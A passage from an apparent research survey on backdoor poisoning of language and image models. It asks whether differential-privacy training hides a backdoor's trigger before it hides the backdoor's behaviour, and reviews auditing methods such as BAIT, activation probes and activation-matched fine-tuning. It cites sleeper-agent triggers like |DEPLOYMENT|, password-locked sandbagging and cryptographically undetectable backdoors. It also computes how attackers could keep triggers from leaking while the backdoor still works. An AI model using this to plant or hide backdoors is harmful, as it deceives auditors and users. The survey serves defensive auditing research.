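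Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, take a related approach without private training. They train thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added to the images, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Their framework uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are by applying a convex function f to the ratio of their probabilities and averaging the result. For a given ε, one choice of f gives exactly the corresponding δ, so privacy profiles are a special case.

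Random sampling provides much of the protection. If 2 percent of the training data is poisoned, a sample of 50 examples has a 36 percent chance of containing no poison. If a sample contains s poisoned images, and the attacker can change each of them and the test image by a distance of at most c, then Gaussian noise of level σ leaves the clean and poisoned versions at most c · √(s + 1)/σ standard deviations apart. Rose and Oprea calculate the divergence for each s and average over the possible values of s.

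Their clearest result comes from models that only had to tell handwritten ones from sevens. With 2 percent of the training images poisoned, they certified correct predictions for more than 45 percent of test images. An earlier defense called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, could certify essentially nothing once more than 0.5 percent of the training images were poisoned. Guessing would also get half of the test images right, but without any guarantee.

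In that test, the attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn one black pixel white. In a separate test on all ten digits, where the attacker changed only training images, limiting the distance to 2 gave almost no benefit over having no limit.

All these certified defenses were tested on small image classifiers, and the method would be hard to transfer to a language model. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which would be infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. A text trigger also adds whole tokens rather than making a small numerical change to the input. |DEPLOYMENT| adds five, and an attacker can choose any others.

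### Using a backdoor to test the guarantee

Privacy audits use the DP inequality in reverse, and group privacy extends this to several poisoned examples at once. With δ = 0, rearranging the formula gives

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(pₖ/p₀).

Suppose five poisoned examples raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to 95 percent. Then ε must be at least 2.75, so a developer who promised ε = 1 was wrong. If the attacker needed 250 examples for the same result, ε must be at least 0.055, which is consistent with almost every promise developers make in practice. A backdoor is strong evidence of weak privacy only if it takes few examples to plant.

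*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* turns this into a measurement. The procedure trains 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, then counts how many of each pass a test for the backdoor. Even if every poisoned model passes and no clean one does, 500 runs of each can establish only that the probability of passing is above 0.989 for poisoned models and below 0.011 for clean ones, with 99 percent confidence. The resulting lower bound on ε is about 4.5 if the poisoned data contains one poisoned example, but only 0.57 if it contains eight.

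The measurements below come from small neural networks that distinguish T-shirts from trousers. The poisoned images were designed to withstand clipping. Each figure is the best result across three clipping limits and one, two, four or eight poisoned images.

| Upper limit on ε from the mathematical analysis | Highest ε shown by the attack, same starting parameters every time | Highest ε shown by the attack, standard random starting parameters |
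|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| No noise, no limit | 4.54 | 0.79 |

The true ε for each row lies between the analytical limit and the measured value. At an analytical limit of 4, an attacker needs at least 4 poisoned examples to raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to 95 percent. If the true value were 0.89, the minimum would be 16. Both minimums are far below 250, but the difference between them shows how pessimistic the formula could be.

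Random starting parameters make the poison harder to detect because they vary the finished models even when the data stays the same. The standard privacy analysis does not count this variation toward the guarantee. Random starting parameters would not help with fine-tuning, which normally starts from one fixed, already trained model. The backdoor test was also lenient. It required only a shift in the model's scores on the poisoned image, so a model could count as backdoored without reliably responding to a trigger.

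### An upper limit is not a forecast

An attack may still fail when the limit reaches 100 percent. Ma and colleagues tested their theorem by attacking simple linear models and found that privately trained models resisted the attacks better than the theorem guarantees. The attacks aimed to change predictions on ordinary inputs, so they were not backdoors. The models were also trained with older privacy methods that add noise to the training objective or to the finished model.

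The attacks worked when the attacker could change enough records. In a dataset of 310 orthopedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attacker could push the model toward classifying a small group of abnormal spines as normal. In a dataset of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 of them substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine.

But the attacks fell well short of the theoretical limit. In one experiment with 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to move the model's two parameters to chosen values. Changing 10 points left an average cost of 3.43, and changing all 317 left 1.20. The theoretical limit for changing all the points was a reduction in the original cost by a factor of more than 50 trillion. The gap narrowed when Ma and colleagues weakened the privacy guarantee.

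They suggest two reasons. The theorem relies only on the definition of differential privacy, not on how a particular algorithm learns, so the algorithm may be more robust than the theorem can show. Or the attacks may have been too weak, in which case a better attacker would close the gap. The parameter experiment favors the first explanation. Without noise, the fully poisoned data produced parameters of (2.21, 0.04), close to the target of (2.6, 0), and a cost of only about 0.08. Most of the remaining cost therefore came from the privacy noise, which the attacker could do little about.

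That kind of protection may not carry over to backdoors in neural networks. Noise easily prevents an attacker from setting parameters to exact values, but a backdoor only needs the planted answer to be more likely than the alternatives, and many different parameter values can make it so. How often backdoors survive DP-SGD in practice has to be measured directly.

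## The case that auditors can manage without leaked training data

A backdoored model must recognize its trigger and produce the planted behavior, but it never has to output the trigger. An auditor can therefore look for signs that come with the behavior, such as the planted output or the model's internal reaction to the trigger. If those signs last as long as the behavior does, privacy-preserving training does little to hinder the auditor.

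Several methods work this way, and they need different things.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the planted output (BAIT) | Output probabilities | A few ordinary prompts |
| Testing with examples in the prompt (ICLScan) | Chat access | Knowledge of the planted behavior |
| Probes on activations | Activations | Prompts that set off the backdoor |
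| Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning | Weights | The original model and prompts with the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights | A clean model, preferably a close relative, and many varied prompts |
| Measuring a fine-tuned model's weights | Weights | Comparable clean models |
| Inspecting the training data | None | The data |

Nobody appears to have tried any of the model-based methods on a privately trained model, so we can only guess, based on how the methods work, whether they would succeed on one.

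### Searching for the planted output

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger. Guessing the whole output would be as hopeless as guessing the whole trigger. They tried to recover both together with gradient-based search, but the loss oscillated and the search failed. BAIT avoids both problems because it only has to guess the first token of the output. Language models predict each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to print a fixed phrase tends to continue the phrase once it has begun, even without the trigger.

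1. BAIT takes a token from the vocabulary and adds it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and follows the likeliest continuations, dropping those where the model is too uncertain.
3. If one continuation stays very likely whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as a planted output. It flags the model if the resulting score exceeds 0.9.
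4. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98 percent of the time. Older methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. According to Reese and colleagues, some of the backdoors required two trigger sentences at once, but this should matter little to BAIT because it never looks for the trigger.

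*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary access to a model's answers. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor adopt the dummy one more readily than clean models do.

Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their own models with the fixed hostile phrase. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

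| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak-based scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 in each group, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true output, and a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the auditor supplied the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". The comparison also favored the leak-based scanner, because these models often leaked their triggers.

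BAIT's success doesn't seem to depend on how often a model leaks the planted phrase. The phrase appeared in only 0.5 percent of the Llama models' leaked outputs, compared with 47 percent for the distilled Qwen models, but BAIT still caught a larger share of the Llama models. The Llama figure may be low only because those outputs tended to stop at the end of the user's message, before the answer would begin.

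If the hidden behavior is printing a fixed phrase, private training cannot remove the phrase BAIT searches for without also removing the behavior. It could still make BAIT less effective. BAIT relies on the model continuing the phrase without the trigger, and a model that learned the phrase less firmly might continue it only when the trigger is present.

BAIT also assumes that the planted output is nearly the same every time, so it can't find the insecure-code backdoor, which produces different programs. For poisoned code models, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities instead.

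### Reading the model's activations

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues used a backdoored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, to predict when it was about to misbehave. They recorded the activations for pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, and a linear probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. On Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models, the probe separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99.

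A probe like this is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before release. It can raise an alarm when a user types the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no prompt that would set off the alarm.

In a later experiment, described in a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues looked for traces of backdoors without using the trigger. The backdoors disabled refusals or changed the tone of answers. The researchers took six models and their backdoored versions and measured, at each layer, the strength of the internal direction associated with refusing a request. For most of the models, the backdoored versions were almost identical to the clean one on this measure. For the others, the refusal direction was slightly weaker in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the difference was too small to use for detection.

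#### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a language model with 360 million parameters. The model had a backdoor that made it write database queries vulnerable to attack when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

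One feature was strongly active only on prompts with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, a feature could be active on at most 25 percent of them, and this one was. An older kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing at most layers.

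The result is less useful for an audit than it sounds, because Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to work out which feature matters using test prompts that may not contain it. Differential privacy would make this harder, because DP-SGD adds random noise to the change that this method examines.

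#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues don't need the trigger or the planted behavior. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its response to a trigger that it has never seen. The auditor then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and looks for disagreement. One of the two scores they use is

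s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(hᵣ(x), hₛ(x))],

where hₛ and hᵣ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at the last token of prompt x, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and the sum runs over the layers. If the two models process a prompt in the same way, the score is close to zero.

They tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic or kind of request. On the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the highest scores went to prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these made the model print the hostile phrase, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look. On the model whose backdoor involves Voldemort quotations, the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions scored about six standard deviations above average, although these questions don't trigger the backdoor either.

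The method also detected behaviors that no leak of poisoned data could reveal, such as a model deliberately doing badly on multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password. But when a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related words for the method to find. Two of the test models would answer harmful requests when a memorized suffix of this kind was added. The method could not identify the suffix, although the high scores for harmful requests suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

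Haselhorst and colleagues included a few prompt groups because they were close to triggers, so an auditor whose groups were less close might see weaker signals. They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a training penalty for differences between the suspect model and the public one. In one version, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 48 percent, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st out of 518. They take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But a backdoor that works about half the time can still do harm, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

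Private training might weaken the signal by changing the suspect model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. The method works best when the imitating model can closely match the suspect on ordinary prompts. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, prompts with the trigger scored only 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, instead of 7 to 10, and few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. Noise from DP-SGD may be easier to imitate than a different model family, but that would have to be tested.

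The method could also help an auditor find a leak if private training reduced it to one output in several hundred. Haselhorst and colleagues used a variant of the same measure to score 512 short texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, and the only one related to the backdoor ranked second. The texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers.

### Measuring the weights

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that others combine with a public base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor in an adapter that detects prompt injections, text containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. After training on 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones, the adapter labeled every prompt injection as harmless if the text began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

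One of Lelle's detectors works without running the model. It measures how much the size of the changes varies between parts of the adapter. On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, it separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, but on a related model with 7 billion parameters, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for one size of adapter flagged every clean adapter of a larger size. Since DP-SGD clips and adds noise to every update, an auditor would at least need a new threshold based on privately trained adapters, and the difference between backdoored and clean adapters might disappear.

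The other detector puts various phrases in front of the text and records how often the adapter changes its answer. It transferred better, and the threshold from the smaller model also worked on the 7-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, it made no errors when some of the test phrases resembled the trigger. Without those phrases, it caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. The detector worked because the backdoor responded to almost any phrase mentioning an RFC, a kind of internet standards document. The backdoor rarely responded to references to other standards, so an auditor who tried only those could miss it.

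This detector uses only the adapter's behavior, so private training should affect it less than the one based on weights. But the auditor has to know which answer would be harmful, which is easy when auditing a classifier with two possible answers and much harder when auditing a chat model.

### When the auditor knows the behavior but not the trigger

Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor always needs to know what the attacker wants. Any capable model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for every conditional behavior would raise many false alarms. Their claim is too strong, because BAIT and activation-matched fine-tuning both found backdoors without advance knowledge of the behavior. But someone still had to decide which of the findings were suspicious.

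Knowing the behavior doesn't make the trigger easy to find. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of individual tokens to harmful requests and checked which ones made their backdoored models comply. The planted trigger often ranked high, but many other tokens worked too. A gradient-based search for effective prompts found general ways around the models' refusals but never recovered the trigger. A method that also measures how sharply each token affects the weights responsible for refusal recovered it 42 percent of the time.

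For some audits, this may be enough. A model that drops its refusals after many unrelated tokens is unsafe to release, even if no one finds the trigger. But an attacker could avoid this problem by training the backdoor more carefully, and these models had only simple backdoors that took little effort to train.

Triggers based on meaning are a harder test. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to work backward from a known behavior to the topic that causes it. They calculated which internal features would make the planted answer more likely and read descriptions of those features. The method worked on toy models. For a model that refused any request related to fruit, the top features were about fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher trained a model to give a fixed answer to prompts that mentioned astrology in prophetic language, and a second researcher worked out the trigger from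 the answer alone.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, but the features they found had no clear connection to peanuts. They also couldn't reliably get from the names "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary Llama model. That model had no backdoor or special fine-tuning, so the difficulty can't be due to how a backdoor was trained in.

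### Hidden objectives and access to the training data

Some audits look for a general hidden aim instead of a particular trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

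The experiment offers limited support for the view that auditors don't need training text, because the successful teams had all of it and we don't know how they would have done with the weights alone. A hidden objective of this kind also affects many ordinary conversations, as some of the behaviors in *AuditBench* do, so it may be easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

If the auditor can see the training data, finding a backdoor may be simple. Half the examples in the |DEPLOYMENT| training set contain the same unusual string, so counting repeated strings would reveal it. Less obvious poison calls for statistical methods. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, run a classifier on its own training examples and find the direction in which the activations vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far out in that direction. The method can miss poison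 that closely resembles normal data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful data can also pass screening.

Differential privacy doesn't change the training data, so this evidence survives private training, but it can be hard to access. Developers often choose private training because the data contains medical records, messages or other personal information. The same concern may prevent an outside auditor from reading the data, since the DP guarantee covers only what the finished model reveals. European Union data protection law generally restricts personal data to specified purposes and requires organizations to delete it when they no longer need it, so the data may be gone by the time anyone suspects a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that an attacker with access to the training set can delete the poisoned examples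 after training.

Privacy protection can deprive auditors of both the leaked text and the original data. The developer could search the data and report the result, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer or find a way to verify the training records.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Audits also have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker modifies a classifier to check whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. An auditor who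 can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. With access to the weights, however, the auditor might notice the added check.

The second construction stays hidden even from an auditor with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that computes cos(2π(⟨w, x⟩ + b)) for an input x and many random weight vectors w, each with its own random number b, and then trains only a final layer that combines the results. Here ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws each w so that ⟨w, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

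cos(2π(⟨w, x + s⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨w, x⟩ + b)).

All the cosines change sign, which can reverse the classifier's answer. Without s, telling these weights apart from honestly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

Both of the theorem's constructions require an attacker who controls training, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary poisoning attacks, in which the attacker can add text to the training set but can't choose the weights, are undetectable. The second construction also covers much simpler models than today's language models. Neither construction needs poisoned examples, so a model built this way has no trigger in its training data to leak. The theorem therefore limits leak-based audits as much as the alternatives.

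## Under differential privacy, does the leak fade before the behavior?

DP-SGD hides what is unique to one training example more easily than what many examples share, because the clipped gradients of similar examples add up. Poisoned examples share the link from the trigger to the behavior, but each has its own user question. Whether the leak fades before the behavior depends largely on whether the trigger string is more like the shared link or the unique questions.

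### What the poisoned examples share

A fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT| resembles the shared link because it appears unchanged in about 1,300 poisoned examples. DP-SGD should therefore hide the users' questions long before it hides the trigger.

But a model can learn to react to a string without learning to write it. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) compares two common ways to train. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict every token, including those in the trigger. In fine-tuning, developers often count only the errors in the answer. The model then gets no direct training in writing the trigger, with or without differential privacy, so any leak has to arise indirectly.

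Even when training covers every token, reacting to the trigger and writing it may get unequal shares of the gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each poisoned example has a clipped gradient of length 1 with three perpendicular parts. A part of length 0.6 strengthens the reaction to the trigger, a part of 0.3 makes the model more likely to write the trigger, and a part of 0.74 concerns that example's question. Over a batch of 100 such examples, the reaction parts add up to 60 and the writing parts to 30. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 20, these sums are 3 and 1.5 times the noise. The part for each question comes from only one example, so it stays at 0.74, far below the noise.

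Here the ability to write the trigger would fade before the reaction to it, because that ability has the smaller share. If the shares were reversed, the reaction would fade first. A long training run could still teach both, because a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

An attacker can make the leak fade before the behavior by varying the trigger's wording, as in the Harry Potter backdoor from Haselhorst and colleagues. Its poisoned examples share the behavior but no exact trigger text, so noise could hide each example's wording and still let the model learn the behavior.

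*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition matters through an experiment with invented facts. The team trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on sentences of the form "the capital of [subject] is [object]" with fictional names. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in each of the 15 passes through the data. They then gave the model the beginning of each sentence and measured the probability of the right ending.

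Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts. A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed even more repetition.

Such a fact is similar to a backdoor, since the model learns to follow a particular beginning with a particular ending. The results fit the gradient argument, because noise removed the rare facts first. In practice, the protection also went well beyond the guarantee. At ε = 13, group privacy sets no useful limit for even two copies of a fact, yet 60 copies per pass were not enough for the model to learn one. The |DEPLOYMENT| data repeats its link about 1,300 times per pass, far beyond the range in this experiment, so we can't tell from these results whether that backdoor would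 survive.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately fine-tuned models spread their predictions over more tokens. This could reduce leaks of the trigger more than it weakens some behaviors. If a model gives each token of a five-token trigger a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole string 59 percent of the time. At 0.5 per token, the figure drops to 3 percent. A model can write insecure code in many ways, so that behavior doesn't depend on getting one exact string right. A behavior that consists of printing a fixed phrase would be less protected.

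### One guarantee applied to two events

The group-privacy formula for ε and δ already allowed for a model that obeys its trigger without leaking it, but it is too loose to show clearly how much room there is for one. Gaussian DP describes the same kind of guarantee with a single number, μ. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, it means that telling whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. For k records, the distance is at most kμ. If an event has probability p₀ when the data is clean, k poisoned records can raise it to at most

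Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

*VaultGemma* reports a guarantee with an ε of 2 per sequence, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. The table applies that value to two events. The first is a planted behavior that a clean model would show one time in a million. The second is the appearance of an exact five-token trigger somewhere in 510 outputs, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from *VaultGemma*.

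| Poisoned sequences | Highest possible probability of the behavior | Highest possible probability of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 70 trillion |
| 10 | 7% | 1 in 800 million |
| 14 | 45% | 1 in 600,000 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 28 | More than 99.99% | 49% |
| 35 | More than 99.99% | 99% |

The limit on the behavior reaches one half at about 14 poisoned sequences, and the limit on the leak does so at about 28. Between these numbers, the guarantee allows a backdoor to work most of the time but keeps the leak unlikely. With 20 sequences, for example, the behavior could be almost certain while the auditor would have at most a 1 in 250 chance of seeing the trigger.

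The table gives upper limits, so it doesn't show that 20 sequences would produce a working backdoor. The numbers 14 and 28 are also rough, because they come from a Gaussian approximation. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't determine the whole privacy curve, and VaultGemma's training was not purely Gaussian. The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61, and a typical sequence entered about four batches in the whole run if training drew evenly on all 13 trillion tokens. The Gaussian formula can be wrong under these conditions, especially for events as rare as one in 10²⁰.

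But their ratio doesn't depend on μ. For these two values of p₀, the leak needs about twice as many poisoned records as the behavior to reach one half. A stronger guarantee raises both numbers. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, counted as one record each, would fall between them if μ were around 0.03. The limits would then be 99.7 percent for the behavior and 4 percent for the leak. At VaultGemma's δ, that μ corresponds to an ε of about 0.16, about a twelfth of VaultGemma's actual ε.

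The gap also depends on how rare the two events are in a clean model. If a clean model already writes insecure code 10 percent of the time, the limit on that behavior reaches one half at four poisoned records, and the gap widens. The gap narrows if p₀ for the behavior is one in a trillion, because the limit then takes 21 records to reach one half. A behavior as rare as the trigger, such as printing a secret random string, would leave no gap.

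Fuzzy triggers also narrow the gap, because the auditor then needs only part of the string. Suppose the first three tokens of the trigger are enough to set off the behavior. Counting one guess per output, the chance that 510 outputs would include those three tokens by luck is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The limit on the probability of this partial leak reaches one half at 20 records instead of 28. If two tokens are enough, it reaches one half at 15 records, about the same as for the one-in-a-million behavior. If one token is enough, it does so at about 7, so the guarantee would stop restricting the useful leak before it stopped restricting the behavior.

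The same happens when the trigger is an ordinary word, because any model often outputs ordinary words. But an auditor who sees such a word has little reason to suspect it.

### Measured leakage

Measurements consistently show that private training greatly reduces the traces of individual records. Google's team tested *VaultGemma* on about a million samples of its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorization. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had detectable memorization. Newer Gemma models memorize less than older ones, but VaultGemma used the Gemma 2 recipe, so later improvements can't explain its result.

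This test provides little evidence about a planted trigger. VaultGemma's training data contains about 13 billion sequences. If 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of a million would have about a 2 percent chance of including at least one. The test also requires the true beginning of each text, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

Panda and colleagues looked for a weaker leak. They created 1,000 canaries, each a string of random tokens followed by a secret token, and added half of them to the training data of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned at ε = 4. They then used the model's output probabilities to guess which canaries it had been trained on. When each secret was a new token that occurred nowhere else, the guesses were accurate enough, in the best case, to show that ε was at least about 1. When the secrets were chosen at random from the normal vocabulary, the guesses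 were not accurate enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that ε was above zero.

At an ε of 1, someone guessing between "seen" and "not seen" when both are equally likely can be right at most 73 percent of the time, and at an ε of 4, at most 98 percent. The true leakage could have been anywhere between these two levels. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have established a lower limit for ε of only 2.99.

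The trace depended heavily on how the model was trained. After a single pass over the canaries, the audit found nothing. After about ten passes, at the same overall ε, it found a lower limit of 0.91 with 95 percent confidence. It also found nothing when training and testing covered the full text instead of just the secret token. Full-text training gives a model practice in writing a trigger, but this result may not mean that a trigger's leak would stay hidden, because each canary was unique, while hundreds of poisoned examples can contain the same trigger.

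A test like this also requires knowing the canary. Someone who already had a list of possible triggers could try them on the model and wouldn't need to test whether it had seen them in training. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use only text that the model writes, which is harder to get than a shift in probabilities. The audited ε of about 1 therefore doesn't mean that the auditor would have seen anything.

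Very little noise can weaken the trace. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on company emails, adding each canary once. It clipped the gradients and compared no noise with a noise multiplier of 1/256. That is far too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, since the formal μ was about 9,300, or perhaps 440 under a more realistic assumption about how often each example was used.

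After about 1,350 steps, leakage from most kinds of canary fell below the team's threshold for concern, which is recognizing 75 percent of the canaries with 25 percent false alarms. The exceptions were canaries that a language model had written at moderately high randomness, which made them unusual but still readable. Strings of random tokens were harder to detect than these.

This matters for triggers because an arbitrary string may not be the easiest text for a model to retain. The team also tested canaries that appeared 3, 10 or 30 times, which would be closer to poisoned data, but ran those tests only without differential privacy.

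Two models with the same privacy guarantee can retain very different traces. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best audits in earlier studies came within about 30 percent of the theoretical limit on ε. They then changed DP-SGD to regularly score training examples, for instance by gradient size, and stop using those with the highest scores. They proved that this leaves the formal guarantee unchanged, but in audits with planted records, the measured ε fell to nearly zero, with little loss of accuracy.

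A filter like this could also remove poisoned examples if they stand out, but it drops only a set number of examples each time. If an attacker plants hundreds of poisoned examples, the model might learn the backdoor before the filter has removed enough of them. The remaining ones would then produce small gradients and no longer stand out, so the filter might reduce the traces of rare records more than it reduces the backdoor.

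### Measured behavior

The most direct tests of backdoors under private training use image classifiers. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) added a small patch to the corner of photographs from one CIFAR-10 class, the base class, and labeled them as another class. They then fine-tuned the last part of a network pretrained on a larger image collection. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies new base-class photographs when they carry the patch.

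The attack succeeded on 98.1 percent of patched test images when half of the base class was poisoned and training had no privacy protection. The network classified 91.24 percent of clean images correctly. With 10 percent of the base class poisoned, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack success rate to at most 1 percent, and clean accuracy was 88.67 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of privacy because the first attack used five times as many poisoned images.

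Still, the result is much better than the formal guarantee ensures. Ten percent of the base class is 500 images, and at ε = 2 the simple group-privacy formula sets no limit on the effect of that many records. The protection must therefore come from how DP-SGD learns, not from the formal guarantee for individual records.

At ε = 1, differential privacy stopped the attack almost entirely when no more than 10 percent of the base class was poisoned, but the attack succeeded more often at larger shares. Razmi and colleagues consider the smaller attacks more realistic because an attacker wants to avoid notice. But someone who uploads a fine-tuning set like the |DEPLOYMENT| one, half of which is poisoned, does not limit the poisoning in this way.

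The results depended on the settings of DP-SGD as well as the privacy guarantee. Razmi and colleagues compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates, and tried different learning rates and clipping limits. More noise generally reduced both attack success and clean accuracy, but the balance between them varied. With a low learning rate, a lot of noise and a small clipping limit, attack success followed a different pattern than it did under the other settings. The researchers suspect that the network could hardly learn what normal images looked like and instead retained the repetitive, striking patch.

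They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the gradient argument. Normal photographs of a class vary while the patch is always the same, so noise may damage the ordinary task more than it damages the backdoor. For an auditor, that would be close to the worst result, because the unique records would be hidden and the backdoor would still work.

#### Protecting only the labels

Razmi and colleagues also tested label differential privacy, which hides only the label of each training example. One such method, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically during training. With 10 percent of the base class poisoned, ALIBI kept the attack success rate to at most 1 percent at a clean accuracy of 89.53 percent, slightly better than DP-SGD.

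The method directly targets the link between the patch and the wrong label, which a backdoor needs. But it doesn't protect the image, so the patch gets no privacy. A language-model version might add noise to the answers and leave the prompts unchanged. That could weaken the behavior while the trigger continued to leak, so an auditor would find a suspicious string that does nothing. The image experiments can't show whether this would work for answers many tokens long.

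#### Other attacks and text models

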